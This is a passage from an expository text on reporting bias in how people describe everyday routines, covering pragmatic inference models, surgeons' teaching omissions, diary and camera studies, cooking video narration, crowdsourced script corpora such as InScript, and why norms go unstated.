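Kravtchenko and Demberg (2022), in *Modeling atypicality inferences in pragmatic reasoning*, describe the inference using the rational speech act model, which expresses Grice's idea of cooperative conversation as probability calculations. In this model, a listener works out what a speaker meant by asking why the speaker chose those words over the alternatives, including saying nothing.

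The calculation must distinguish whether John paid on this occasion (*s*) from how often he usually pays (*h*). If John pays 95% of the time, *h* is 0.95, which is also the probability that he paid today. The words used are *u*. The symbol ∝ means "in proportion to", so each set of results must be scaled to add up to 1.

The model begins with an imaginary literal listener, who takes words at face value:

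L₀(s | u, h) ∝ ⟦u⟧(s) × P(s | h)

The term ⟦u⟧(s) is 1 if the words are true in situation *s* and 0 if they are false. A literal listener who hears "He paid the cashier" is certain that John paid, while one who hears nothing about payment relies on John's habits and is 95% sure that he did.

Next comes a speaker who wants this listener to know what happened, but who would also like to save effort:

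S₁(u | s, h) ∝ e^(−λC(u)) × L₀(s | u, h)^α

*C* is the effort an utterance takes, and λ is how much weight the speaker gives to that effort. The speaker therefore weighs a small gain in the listener's certainty against the effort of saying another sentence. The exponent α determines how strongly the speaker prefers the utterance that informs the listener best. If α is low, the speaker chooses almost at random.

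Finally, a pragmatic listener reasons backward from what the speaker said, considering both what happened and what John's habits are:

L₁(s, h | u) ∝ S₁(u | s, h) × P(s | h) × P(h)

P(h) is what the listener believed about John's habits before the remark. Kravtchenko and Demberg estimated it from ratings by people who had not seen the remark.

A small hypothetical example shows how the inference arises. Suppose John pays either 95% of the time or half the time, and the listener is 90% sure it is 95%. The speaker knows that John paid today and can say so or stay silent. Silence has a cost of 0. As in Kravtchenko and Demberg's model, a plain statement has a cost of 3, λ is 1 and α is 7. The cost multiplies the statement's weight by e^(−3), or about 0.05.

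| | If John pays 95% of the time | If John pays half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Listener's belief before the remark | 90% | 10% |
| Literal listener's confidence that John paid, if the speaker leaves it out | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Weight of leaving it out (the confidence to the power of 7) | 0.698 | 0.008 |
| Weight of saying it (certainty, reduced by the cost) | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| Probability that the speaker says it | 6.7% | 86.4% |
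| Listener's belief after the remark | 57% | 43% |

A speaker who knows that John reliably pays would hardly ever mention that he paid, but one who knows that he often doesn't pay usually would. The listener gets the bottom row by multiplying three probabilities for each possibility: the earlier belief, the chance that John paid, and the chance that the speaker would say so. This gives 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.067, or about 0.057, for the reliable John and 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.864, or about 0.043, for the unreliable one. Scaled to add up to 1, these become 57% and 43%. The listener's average estimate of how often John pays falls from 90.5% to about 76%.

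Suppose instead that the listener had seen John pay in security camera footage. No speaker chose to mention it, so seeing him pay is simply evidence that he pays, and the listener's estimate rises from 90.5% to about 92.5%. The same fact can thus raise or lower the estimate, depending on whether the listener sees it or hears about it. This helps explain why people rated apples as slightly more usual after hearing about them. A speaker might mention apples whether or not John usually buys them, so the remark is mainly evidence that he buys them.

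The inference depends on the speaker being reluctant to waste words. If α is 1 in the example, the estimate stays at about 91%, because a speaker who chooses haphazardly might mention paying for no reason. A listener who thinks Susan is a rambling storyteller should therefore draw no conclusion about John.

This version of the model reproduces the drop in people's ratings, but not the effect of emphasis. "He paid!" takes more effort than "He paid", so the speaker is less likely to choose it. But the extra effort makes it less likely by the same factor whether or not John is reliable, so the exclamation mark doesn't change the listener's odds that he is.

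Kravtchenko and Demberg solve this by allowing for inattention, adapting a "noisy channel" model that Bergen and Goodman had developed for mishearing. A listener may miss a plain "He paid", or may remember it when the speaker never said it. Kravtchenko and Demberg include the second mistake because Bower and colleagues' readers made it. The model sets the chance of either mistake at 1% for the plain statement and 0.01% for the emphatic versions.

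In the revised model, speakers have more reason to emphasize surprising news because they have more to lose if the listener misses it. A listener who remembers a plain "He paid" must also consider that the speaker may not have mentioned paying and that memory filled the gap. This is much less likely with "Oh yeah, and he paid". The revised model therefore predicts stronger inferences from the emphatic versions, as the experiments found.

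The match is only in the general pattern. Kravtchenko and Demberg chose the costs and the chances of confusion by judgment rather than fitting them to data. They also did not test what the model implies about speakers, but its main implication, that speakers almost never mention something that happens 95% of the time, agrees with the experiments on instruments.

The revised model is less realistic about moderately common events. Its speakers always mention something that happens half the time, such as buying apples, but real shoppers buy many things they never mention. The modeled speaker's only goal is to tell the listener whether a particular event happened, regardless of how interesting it is. The model therefore covers steps that people omit because the listener can infer them, but not steps they omit because nobody cares about them.

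### When a text spells out the obvious

Stating the obvious can suggest that it is unusual. In these experiments, people who hear that John paid conclude that he doesn't usually pay, but they still believe that shoppers generally do. If a newcomer who doesn't know this rule reads that a certain shop's customers paid for their goods, the newcomer cannot tell whether the writer mentioned it because paying is rare there or just to be thorough.

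Mentioning an obvious step can imply an accusation when the step is also a norm. Kravtchenko and Demberg note that someone who hears that John paid might take him for a shoplifter, whereas "Mary ate at the restaurant" implies at worst that she often goes only for a drink. Chi and colleagues' finding about unflattering inferences is consistent with this. Speakers who want to be fair to John therefore have a reason not to mention that he paid, besides saving words.

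Much redundant speech carries no such suggestion. Kravtchenko and Demberg cite studies in which people ask for "the red cup" when there is only one cup, and listeners often don't mind, because the color can help them find it. Speakers also state obvious steps to introduce something else. "He paid the cashier. Then he noticed it was his classmate" does not suggest that John usually leaves without paying, since paying only sets the scene, as entering does in "After she entered the restaurant". Such sentences are useful to a script learner because they state a routine step without implying that it was unusual.

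The purpose of a text also matters. "Pay the cashier" in a guide for new arrivals should not raise suspicion, because the guide is meant for people who don't know what to do. The same information in Susan's gossip casts doubt on whether John usually pays. A script learner that only counts mentions would treat both as evidence that shoppers pay. A learner modeled on Kravtchenko and Demberg's participants would lower its estimate of how often John pays after processing Susan's remark, but it should not lower its estimate for shoppers because of the guide. To interpret an obvious statement correctly, it would need information about whom the writer was addressing and what the writer expected them to know.

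## Accounts checked against a record of the task

Grigoroglou and Papafragou's films each tested a single detail, the instrument. A whole routine can have dozens of steps, and researchers need a record of the task to find out how many of them people leave out. Comparing an account with such a record is the most direct way to study omissions, because researchers can count the missing steps.

The record may be a task list or a recording. A task list sets out what a competent person should do, including decisions that nobody else can see. But if someone skips a step on the list and so doesn't mention it, the comparison will wrongly count it as unstated. A recording avoids this mistake because it shows what the person did, but it can't show what they were thinking. For example, a film of a shopper holding an egg carton open would not show what she was looking for.

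### Surgeons teaching a procedure

Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (2008), in *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*, filmed three expert surgeons as each taught a colonoscopy, an examination of the large bowel with a flexible camera. The learners, who watched, were junior doctors with little experience of the procedure. All three surgeons were known in their department as outstanding teachers, and the researchers told them to think aloud and be as thorough as possible.

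The researchers then compared what the surgeons had said with a checklist of 26 essential steps and 16 decisions. They scored each step twice, once for whether the surgeon said what to do and once for whether the surgeon explained how.

| | Steps named | Steps explained | Decisions described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon A | 61% | 50% | 43% |
| Surgeon B | 46% | 30% | 25% |
| Surgeon C | 50% | 26% | 38% |

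Even the most thorough surgeon didn't mention ten of the 26 steps and explained only half of them. The checklist covers more than hand movements. It begins with obtaining the patient's informed consent, which is a norm as well as a step, and checking that the equipment works, which is a background condition. But Sullivan and colleagues report only totals, so their results don't show whether the surgeons were more likely to omit obtaining consent or using lubricant.

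*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) describes a similar study of cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation that opens the windpipe through the front of the neck. Three experts taught the procedure on camera, and the researchers compared their words with a list of 46 steps. On average, the experts omitted 71% of the clinical knowledge steps (10 of 14), 51% of the action steps (14 of 27) and 73% of the decision steps (3.6 of 5). They told learners to do about 13 things but explained how to do fewer than four of them, and the paper puts the rate of such explanations at 13%.

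Each study had three teachers, all at the University of Southern California, so the exact percentages don't mean much. Surgeon A explained almost twice as many steps as Surgeon C, so the averages could easily have been different with other surgeons. The studies are better evidence that good teachers can still leave out about half of a procedure when they are trying to be complete.

The task lists may also be incomplete, because researchers built them from experts' accounts. Sullivan and colleagues found no established list of steps for a colonoscopy, so they made their own by interviewing the same three surgeons. If all three performed a step without noticing it, and none mentioned it in the interviews, the checklist would lack that step too, and the true number of omissions would be higher than the reported one.

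Other features of the checklist could make the number too high. One step is optional, and another is removing polyps, which a surgeon had less reason to mention if the patient had none. The researchers scored what the surgeons said against the checklist without first using the film to cross off steps that a surgeon hadn't performed. The results therefore measure how complete the teaching was, which is slightly different from reporting bias.

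### Cognitive task analysis

Both studies used cognitive task analysis, a set of interview methods for finding out what experts decide and know during a task as well as what they visibly do. The details vary, but a typical analysis goes as follows:

1. The expert performs the task on camera while explaining it. In *Task analysis method for procedural training curriculum development*, a doctor inserted a tube into a large vein of a mannequin and explained the procedure as if to a first-year resident.
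2. The expert describes the task again from memory, without prompting, and tries to add anything they left out the first time. Researchers call this free recall.
3. An interviewer goes through the video with the expert and asks about each decision. For example, one decision on the colonoscopy list is how hard the surgeon can push without causing harm. The interviewer might ask what the surgeon feels or sees that tells them to stop.
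4. The researchers combine the accounts of several experts into one list of steps and decisions.
5. Experts review the combined list and settle their disagreements.

For the last two stages, some researchers use a version of the Delphi method, in which experts comment on a draft over several rounds until they agree. *Cognitive task analysis-based training in surgery*, a review of research on training courses, found that three of the seven studies that described their interviews used this method. The other four reached agreement by discussion or by circulating documents for review.

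In the cricothyrotomy study, experts described an average of 20 of the 46 steps (44%) in free recall and 31 (66%) after interview prompting. The average expert still left out 15 steps, so researchers combine several accounts.

It is unclear how many experts are needed. Sullivan and colleagues chose three because research in other fields suggested that two to five would be enough, but they note that nobody had established the number for surgery. The *Joint EAES-SAGES framework for developing procedure-specific surgical quality assessment tools*, guidelines from two surgical societies, typically calls for more than 15 experts, or for interviews to continue until they produce nothing new. It estimates that the work takes three to six months. Even the small colonoscopy analysis took about 30 hours.

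Some studies have also examined whether the recovered steps help learners. In five studies included in the training review, learners knew more about a procedure after a course based on cognitive task analysis, but there was no comparison group to show whether another course would have taught them as much. Sullivan and colleagues cite stronger evidence from two randomized studies in surgery, which both found that such courses improved learning.

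Interviewers can adapt the method to ordinary work. A common version asks experts to recall a critical incident, but this would tend to miss routine steps, since people remember interruptions better. In *Exploring everyday work as a dynamic non-event and adaptations to manage safety*, interviewers instead asked anaesthesia staff to reflect on charts of realistic working situations, with each task laid out along a timeline. An interviewer could do the same with a chart of a shopping trip.

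### Why willing teachers omit steps

Sullivan and colleagues attribute the omissions to automation, the process by which practice makes a skill run without conscious attention. Beginners rely on declarative knowledge, which consists of facts they can recall and state. Over years of practice, they develop procedural knowledge, which is knowledge of how to do the task. Its steps blend together and run faster than conscious thought. Experts no longer notice the individual steps, so they can't list them all even when they try. On this account, surgeons leave out steps when teaching for the same reason that shoppers can check the eggs without remembering it.

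Sullivan and colleagues considered whether the surgeons were leaving out details on purpose, since teachers may avoid overloading a beginner. To guard against this, they asked the surgeons for a complete description during the procedure and again afterwards, when they also asked what the surgeons might have left out.

The surgeons may also have relied on common ground, seeing no need to describe what the learners could watch them do. This could explain why they so rarely said how to perform a step, but the cricothyrotomy results suggest that it is not the main reason for the missing steps. The figures for the teaching sessions imply that experts stated about 40% of all the steps while demonstrating the procedure. In free recall, with no demonstration to rely on, the figure was only 44%.

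But automation probably isn't the whole explanation. If experts had completely lost access to their automated steps, they could not have recalled 11 of them when questioned. They may know these steps but need a reminder to think of them. Automation also accounts less easily for the missing clinical knowledge. If these items are facts about the patient or the procedure, as their name suggests, they are declarative knowledge, which should be easier to state than actions. Yet the experts omitted them more often.

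Neither study compared experts with doctors who had only recently learned the procedure, which would be a better test. If experts leave out steps because those steps have become automatic, the newer doctors should mention more of the steps they perform.

### Diaries checked against cameras

Surgery differs greatly from household routine because it takes years to learn and every step has a medical purpose. For everyday activities, researchers have compared people's own records of their day with pictures from cameras worn round the neck.

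Kelly, Thomas and colleagues (2015), in *Developing a Method to Test the Validity of 24 Hour Time Use*, asked volunteers in Oxfordshire to keep a diary of one day in ten-minute slots while wearing a camera that took a picture about every 15 seconds. Within four days, each volunteer went through the pictures with a researcher and said what they had been doing. The 14 people who completed the study recorded an average of 19.2 separate activities in their diaries and described an average of 41.1 in the interviews with pictures.

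The diaries were much better at recording how people spent their time overall. For example, both methods gave an average of about 133 minutes of housework and family care. The diaries seem to have merged short activities into longer ones, with the errors roughly canceling out across the group. Some merging was unavoidable because a two-minute activity is hard to record in a diary with ten-minute slots. Kelly and colleagues suggest that diarists may also skip activities they consider unimportant, such as tea or toilet breaks, but they didn't measure which kinds of activity were missing.

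In a larger study, *A validation study of the Eurostat harmonised European time use study*, Harms, Gershuny and colleagues (2019) compared diaries and camera records from 131 people and found that the diaries were reliable for most purposes. The average daily totals differed by less than 10% for eight of ten types of activity. The two records agreed on the type of activity in 75% of the ten-minute slots.

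The main exception was eating. A diarist would record breakfast as one activity, while the researcher coding the pictures might divide it into spells of eating, chatting and checking email. Both records are correct, but the researcher's is more detailed.

Even the camera records are too coarse to show the steps of a routine. Harms and colleagues merged anything that appeared in fewer than three pictures, or lasted less than about a minute, with the activity before it. A step such as taking a basket would be missing from both records. Kelly and colleagues classed food shopping under housework and family care, so a diarist could omit the whole checkout without creating a mismatch.

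Studies of diet come closer to counting particular omissions, because each snack or drink is a separate item. Chan, Davies and colleagues (2021), in *Using Wearable Cameras to Assess Foods and Beverages Omitted*, had 133 young Australians wear cameras for three days. The participants entered what they ate and drank in a phone app, and a dietitian interviewed them each day about the previous 24 hours. The table shows how many of the occasions recorded by the cameras were reported in the app and in the interviews.

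| | Seen by camera | Reported in interview | Reported in app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main meals | 1,007 | 969 (96%) | 957 (95%) |
| Snacks | 815 | 583 (72%) | 583 (72%) |
| Water | 333 | 313 (94%) | 207 (62%) |
| Other drinks | 991 | 795 (80%) | 802 (81%) |

People rarely forgot a meal, but they left out more than a quarter of their snacks. Embarrassment may have contributed, since in the interviews they omitted 32% of snacks such as cake and chocolate. But they also omitted 24% of healthier snacks, which they had less reason to hide. Even when people reported a meal, they often left out parts of it. In the interviews, they most often omitted vegetables, sauces, fruit and confectionery. The drink they most often omitted was milk, including milk added to something else.

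The interview captured water better than the app did, probably because only the interview included a question about it. The interview was probably not better in general, since the two methods captured almost the same share of other drinks. Sauces followed a similar pattern. The interview had prompts for condiments, which participants omitted 73 times in the interviews and 142 times in the app.

These counts are probably too low. Participants wore the cameras for an average of 8.6 hours a day and could turn them off for privacy, so the cameras missed some food as well. People who know a camera is recording their meals may also report them more carefully.

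### What cooks show but don't say

Cooking videos allow a more detailed comparison of words with actions. Senina, Rohrbach and colleagues (2014), in *Coherent Multi-Sentence Video Description with Variable Level of Detail*, asked crowdworkers to describe 127 films of people preparing simple dishes. Each worker described a film three times: in up to 15 sentences, in three to five, and in one.

Almost all the descriptions mentioned an action, a food and the person cooking. Workers mentioned tools, utensils and appliances less often as the descriptions got shorter, and almost never in the single sentences. They often mentioned water, salt and spices in the long versions, but the single sentences concentrated on the main ingredient and almost never included these. With less space, workers left out details common to most dishes and kept the ones that distinguished a dish from others. Automation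 can't explain these omissions, because the workers were describing someone else's cooking, and a worker who mentions a knife in the long version has plainly noticed it.

People who make instructional videos have plenty of time to describe what they are doing, but they often talk about something else. *A Case Study on Combining ASR and Visual Features* (2019) reports that only 1.6% of about 10,600 video segments contained no detected speech, and that the narrators spoke at close to the normal rate for conversation. *What You Say Is What You Show* (2023) gives examples of narration that doesn't match the action on screen, such as greeting viewers, praising the smell of a dish and suggesting another way to grate cheese. It also cites an estimate that about half of the clips in one large collection don't show what the narrator is talking about.

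*Unsupervised Learning from Narrated Instruction Videos* (2015), which covers tasks such as making coffee and changing a tire, notes that some steps appear on screen but aren't mentioned in the narration. It doesn't say how many.

Blind viewers run into these gaps when they try to follow a video by its sound. In *It's Kind of Context Dependent* (2024), seven blind or low-vision people complained about the lack of detailed narration in how-to videos. One, who watched knitting videos, had to search for people who said what they were doing instead of "And then you go like this." In *Vid2Coach* (Huh, Ashutosh and colleagues, 2025), a blind cook said an instruction to cut carrots left her unsure whether to dice them, how big to make the pieces, and whether the person in the video had peeled them first.

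Huh and colleagues also asked three therapists who teach cooking to blind people to rewrite the narration of one recipe video each. The therapists made an average of eight changes to improve the description of what was on screen. Many of these replaced words such as "this" and "here" with the names of ingredients and tools, so not every change added a missing step. The narrators had relied on viewers to see what those words referred to.

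Zhukov, Alayrac and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-task weakly supervised learning from instructional videos*, collected 2,750 narrated videos of 18 tasks, such as making pancakes, and wrote a list of steps for each task. On average, 31% of the steps listed for a task did not appear in a given video. Someone who checked the narration against the list without watching the video would count many of these as unstated steps.

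Zhukov and colleagues also used the subtitles to estimate when each step took place. For 61% of the steps that did appear, the estimated time missed the step completely. Unspoken steps may account for some of these failures, but so may errors in the subtitles, differences in wording, and narrators who describe an action well before performing it. The narration still helped their program, which correctly located 22.4% of steps when trained with the subtitles, compared with 17% without them.

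A program can also mistake an unstated step for one that didn't happen. Mavroudi, Afouras and Torresani (2023), in *Learning to Ground Instructional Articles in Videos through Narrations*, match the steps in written instructions to videos of the same task. In their example, the instructions for pumpkin puree include washing the pumpkins, but the narrator never mentions it. They reason that the video is therefore unlikely to show this step, so the program can reject it. This is often a sensible guess because many listed steps really are absent, but it would be wrong if the cook washed the pumpkins while talking about something else. Mavroudi and colleagues reduce this risk by also comparing each written step directly with the video images, which could reveal the washing.

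## Step lists and stories written by crowdworkers

A film of an activity shows exactly which steps a person left out of their description, but someone has to make the film and go through it. Researchers who want scripts for dozens of activities usually ask many people to describe the same activity in writing, which is cheaper. They don't know what each writer actually does, but they can compare the descriptions, and a step that one writer leaves out may appear in another's account.

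### Four collections

| Collection | Activities | Texts | What each writer produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| OMICS | 175 | 9,044 | The steps of a household task, to complete a sentence |
| SMILE | 22 | 386 | A list of 4 to 16 short steps |
| DeScript | 40 | About 4,000 | A list of 5 to 16 short steps |
| InScript | 10 | 910 | A story of at least 150 words |

*Common Sense Data Acquisition for Indoor Mobile Robots* (Gupta and Kochenderfer, 2004) describes OMICS (Open Mind Indoor Common Sense), a website that collected everyday knowledge about homes and offices for robots to use. Visitors, who needed no expertise, filled in the blanks in ready-made sentences. *Script Acquisition* (Wanzare, 2019) gives the example "The task water indoor plants involves the steps:", followed by a blank. Other tasks included answering the doorbell and cleaning the floor. Some tasks, such as opening a door, are so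 small that a writer describing a shopping trip would hardly think of them as steps.

The other three collections came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. In *Learning Script Knowledge with Web Experiments*, Regneri, Koller and Pinkal (2010) built SMILE by asking 25 people about each activity. They answered either "What do you do when you...?" or "How do you...?" on a form with 16 lines. Writers earned nine cents for a list and could skip an activity they didn't know. Of the 493 lists they wrote, 386 were good enough to keep.

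*DeScript*, by Wanzare, Zarcone and colleagues, follows the same plan on a larger scale. Together, 320 native speakers of English wrote about 100 lists for each of 40 activities, from washing one's hair to going to a funeral. They had to give the steps they would typically take. They earned 20 cents per list and spent less than three minutes on each, on average.

Modi, Anikina and colleagues (2016) collected the stories in *InScript* by asking 190 people to write about a concrete experience, such as a bus ride or a trip to the grocery store, "as if explaining it to a child". They had tried several versions of the instructions and chose this one because it produced fairly simple and explicit stories. Writers earned 50 cents and took about nine minutes. Modi and colleagues collected 1,000 stories, discarded 9% as poor, and had students label the remaining 910.

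Asking writers to imagine a child as their audience seems to have had some effect. Wanzare quotes one such story about lunch at McDonald's, in which two friends get in line, order, pay the cashier, fetch napkins and find a table. The blogger who described the meal in Hong Kong mentioned none of these things. *Detecting Everyday Scenarios in Narrative Texts* calls the child-directed stories unnatural because they are so explicit. The minimum length may partly explain this explicitness, since a writer who needs 150 words about a bus ride will soon run out of remarkable things to say. Modi and colleagues give no figures for the versions they rejected, so the effect of the imaginary child is unknown.

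### How much detail writers give

Even when asked directly for steps, each writer must decide how finely to divide the activity and where it begins and ends. Four of the SMILE lists about eating at a fast food restaurant contain 7, 8, 10 and 16 steps. Two begin with walking in, one at the counter and one with a look at the menu. All four mention paying, but only one mentions standing in line, and only one mentions clearing the tray.

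The strangest omission is in the longest list, which never mentions eating. Its writer used four steps to describe paying: listening for the total, swiping the card, putting it away and taking the receipt. The list ends with the writer collecting a drink. The form had only 16 lines, so the writer probably ran out of space. Someone counting mentions would record eating as a missing step, even though its absence has nothing to do with habit, common ground or lack of interest.

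The average DeScript list has 8.35 steps. Lists about taking a shower are the longest, averaging 11 steps, and lists about sending food back in a restaurant are the shortest, averaging 6.4. Wanzare suggests that people may list more steps for activities they do often. If so, practice does not make a routine harder to describe, at least at this level of detail. But these are different activities, and taking a shower may simply involve more steps than sending food back. Paying with a credit card is also common, yet its lists average only 6.7 steps.

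Writers' lists also vary more for some activities than for others. Wanzare and colleagues measured the vocabulary overlap between pairs of lists on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.46 for taking a shower but only 0.20 for renovating a room, which fewer people know how to do and which can be done in many ways.

Wanzare and colleagues asked crowdworkers to match steps between two lists for the same activity. Steps were highlighted in the first list, and the workers looked for the corresponding steps in the second. If a step had no match, a worker could mark the gap where it would normally go. For example, "set timer on oven" belongs between putting the cake in the oven and baking it. The workers could also say that no link was possible, which they tended to do for entries that weren't really steps, such as "carefully follow instructions step by step".

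The workers made 31,125 links for ten activities. Of these, 18,512 led to a matching step and 9,508, or 31%, led to a gap. Gaps made up 24% of the links for riding a bus, 32% for grocery shopping and 39% for flying.

Wanzare and colleagues deliberately chose many steps that their software had trouble grouping, so these percentages are not typical omission rates. A writer may also leave out a step because they don't perform it. As Wanzare points out, if one list has steps A, B and C and another has only A and C, one can't tell from the lists whether B is optional or the second writer just left it out.

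Still, the workers could usually place a step that a list lacked. When all three workers each chose only one answer for a step, at least two of them agreed in 80% of cases. This figure counts matches, gaps and impossible links together. People evidently know more about where steps belong than they write down.

The InScript stories give another rough measure. Modi and colleagues drew up a set of labels for each activity, one for each kind of event, such as paying or choosing a seat. Each activity had 19.2 labels on average, and the average story contained 10.1 kinds of event, so a typical story includes only about half of the labelled kinds. Some of the others may not have happened, since not every passenger reads or listens to music on a plane. The amount of detail varied widely, from 1 to 23 kinds of event per story.

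Stories contain only slightly more steps than lists. DeScript's lists for the ten activities in InScript average about 8.6 steps. The story writers took more than three times as long and wrote with a child in mind, but they mentioned only one or two more kinds of event. The comparison is inexact, because a list can divide what InScript treats as one event into several steps, but it suggests that people who write longer accounts use many of the extra words for things other than steps. On average, 42% of the main verbs in the stories did not describe events belonging to the activity.

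### The seat belt

The stories about flying contain the clearest omission in these collections. Modi and colleagues report that more than a third of the writers mentioned fastening their seat belt, but none mentioned unfastening it. They note that people actually do both equally often.

If every passenger fastens and undoes the belt, the reporting bias is somewhat less than 67 percentage points for fastening and 100 for undoing. Without some knowledge of how seat belts work, a script learner that relied on these stories would infer that passengers put on a belt and never take it off.

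The omission carried over from the stories to the labels. Modi and colleagues drafted each set of labels after reading some of the stories, then tested and revised it by labeling five randomly chosen stories. Four students labeled the full collection and marked any event that had no suitable label, and the researchers added labels for the most common of these. The final set for flying covers 29 kinds of event, including buckling the seat belt but not unbuckling it.

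Several things could explain why writers treated the two actions so differently. Getting up and leaving the plane implies undoing the belt, much as paying for a book implies owning it, but a passenger can sit down without fastening a belt. Cabin crew also tell passengers to fasten their belts and check that they have, which makes fastening more memorable. Adults often tell children to buckle up, so the instruction to imagine a child may have reminded writers of fastening. Habit could play a part too, though passengers also fasten their belts out of habit.

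The stories can't show which explanation is right, because nobody asked the writers whether they had thought of undoing the belt. The only explanation that seems safe to rule out is that the action was hard to put into words, since "I took off my seat belt" is an easy sentence to write.

Imagining a child did not help here, although a child who had never flown would need to know how to get out of the seat as well as how to stay in it. This fits the experiments on speakers, in which people adjusted only partly to their listeners. A real child would have tried to stand up and asked for help, which would have shown the writer that a step was missing.

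### What pooling can recover

A natural remedy for incomplete descriptions is to collect more of them and pool the steps. Suppose that each writer mentions a step with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that one writer leaves it out is 1 − *p*, and the chance that all of *n* writers leave it out is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that at least one of them mentions it is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

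The number of descriptions needed to find a step rises quickly as fewer writers mention it. If 10% of writers mention a step, 29 descriptions give a 95% chance of finding it at least once. The same chance takes 149 descriptions if 2% mention it and 299 if 1% do.

A step that appears in only one story does not always get into the script, though. Modi and colleagues added a new label for an event only if they expected it to appear in at least five different stories. They put rarer events, such as one writer's mention of airing the bathroom after a bath, under a general label for "other" events in the activity.

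The table shows what this rule does to steps with different mention rates. It uses the 86 flying stories that Modi and colleagues kept.

| Share of writers who mention the step | Chance of at least one mention in 86 stories | Chance of mentions in at least five stories |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Over 99.9% | 94% |
| 5% | 99% | 43% |
| 2% | 82% | 3% |
| 1% | 58% | 0.2% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% |

A step that 2% of writers mention will probably appear somewhere in the stories, but it has only about a 3% chance of getting its own label. Raising that chance to 50% would take about 230 stories.

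In addition to the labels that met the five-story rule, Modi and colleagues added labels for events that appeared in DeScript but not yet in their own set. Experts had grouped the steps from 50 DeScript lists for each activity and removed steps that appeared only once, along with entries that did not belong to the activity. The removed entries made up 10.5% of all entries, and 19% of those for grocery shopping. A step with a 2% mention rate has about a 26% chance of appearing at least twice in 50 lists. A step could therefore get a label much more easily through DeScript than under the five-story rule, but only if list writers were willing to mention it.

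Researchers have good reason to set such thresholds. The DeScript lists for riding a bus include "pray your bus is on time" and "sing if desired", which few people would want in a script. But a threshold removes any event with a low count, whether people rarely do it or rarely think it worth mentioning. The low count for airing the bathroom after a bath could have either explanation.

Pooling works best when writers omit steps for different reasons. One forgets to mention the basket, another runs out of lines, and a third considers it part of "enter the store", but with enough writers, someone will mention it. Pooling works badly when everyone has the same reason to leave a step out, because *p* is then close to zero for all of them. If only one writer in a thousand would mention a step, 100 lists have about a 10% chance of including it.

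None of the 86 stories mentions undoing a seat belt, but some people might still write about it. If 3.4% of people would do so, a sample of that size would have about a 5% chance of containing no mention. A much larger collection might therefore contain a few. But a program could not tell from the count alone that these rare mentions describe something nearly every passenger does, while other rare mentions describe one person's quirks.

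### What a complete description would be

The strongest objection to treating the missing seat-belt step as a fault comes from Modi and colleagues themselves. In their view, a script is meant to describe "cognitively prominent events", the ones that stand out when people think about an activity, and not every logically necessary step. If none of 86 people describing a flight mentions undoing the belt, then on this view the step is not prominent and the label set is right to omit it.

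The objection has merit, since any step can be divided further and everyone who describes a routine has to stop somewhere. InScript's annotators also excluded from the routine some actions that writers mentioned. When one writer described shutting the door before a bath, the annotators labeled this as related to taking a bath but not part of it.

For some purposes, prominent events are enough. The project behind InScript studies how script knowledge affects what readers find predictable in a text, so its researchers need labels only for the events that writers mention. A label for unbuckling would have gone unused. Prominent events should also be enough for a program that has to recognize that a story is about flying, guess what the storyteller will mention next, or write a story that sounds natural. All these tasks concern what people say about an activity, so a collection of their descriptions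 is the right source.

Step lists and stories written by crowdworkers are not enough for a system that has to carry out the activity, teach it to a newcomer or check whether someone has done it properly. OMICS was intended for robots, which have to perform even the steps that people find too dull to mention. InScript's labels for a flight include fastening the seat belt but not unfastening it, so a robot passenger with only those labels to follow would try to leave its seat with the belt still fastened.

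A human passenger with the same instructions would manage, since anyone who can't get up will look for the buckle. Completeness therefore depends on the user. For practical purposes, a description can be considered complete for a user who can combine it with what they already know to finish the activity without getting stuck or doing something wrong. By this standard, "get off the plane" is complete for an adult who has ridden in a car, but not for a robot that doesn't know that a fastened belt holds its wearer in place. A description for a user who can already operate a buckle doesn't need to list finger movements.

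Counting what people mention isn't enough to meet this standard, because the count doesn't depend on the user. Some later projects changed the task instead. Two examples are VirtualHome, a simulated household in which characters carry out routines, and the Machine-Aided Script Curator, a tool that helps people write scripts.

Using mentions to decide what is prominent is also circular. If an event counts as prominent because enough people mention it, a lack of prominence can't explain why people omit undoing the belt. Bower and colleagues found that readers often have some memory of script actions that a story never stated. For an independent test, researchers could give people the flying stories and later ask whether they had read that the passenger undid the belt. If many thought they had, the step would be part of their script even though none of the writers mentioned it.

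Without such a test, the omission is easy to overlook. A script learner whose output exactly matched InScript's labels for flying would get a perfect score, even though its script never included passengers unfastening their seat belts.

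## Why the unstated part includes the norms

Missing norms are harder to detect than missing steps because a robot can violate a norm and still finish its task. If a robot has never learned to undo a seat belt, the belt will hold it in its seat and the missing step will soon be obvious. But a robot that has never learned to stand in line can walk to the front of the pharmacy, collect the medicine and go home without being physically stopped. A simple argument suggests that people leave norms out of their descriptions very often.

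### From predictable to unsaid

The argument goes as follows:

1. If nearly everyone follows a norm, anyone who knows the activity can predict that a particular person followed it.
2. People tend to leave out what their listeners can predict.
3. So the more secure a norm is, the less often people's accounts of ordinary conduct will mention anyone following it.

The argument assumes that people leave out what is predictable. The experiments with filmed actions support this assumption, since adults mostly left out the usual instrument. But it can fail, because people do mention predictable things that interest them, such as brown hair, or that they are asked to list, such as paying for fast food. The argument therefore applies best to unprompted accounts given to listeners who know the activity.

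People also have reasons to leave norms unstated that don't apply to ordinary steps. Saying that John paid the cashier can sound like an accusation. Many norms are also prohibitions, so a person who obeys them has done nothing that could be reported. For example, shoppers don't mention that they took no food from other people's baskets. *Learning Norms from Stories* (2019) notes a similar problem with teaching by example, because people find it hard to demonstrate a value that consists of not doing something.

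The unstated part includes norms, but it also includes actions that no norm governs. Shoppers rarely mention humming as they walk round the store, for example, and no norm requires or forbids it. In script learning, obligatory actions therefore cannot be identified from their omission alone.

If the argument is right, people should hold norms that they almost never state until someone breaks them. Several researchers have broken norms to see what happens.

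### Lodgers in their own homes

In *Studies of the Routine Grounds of Everyday Activities*, an essay in his 1967 book *Studies in Ethnomethodology*, the sociologist Harold Garfinkel described the best-known attempts to expose unstated norms. He thought that ordinary life rests on countless "background expectancies", which people use all the time but can hardly describe, and that disrupting a routine could make them visible.

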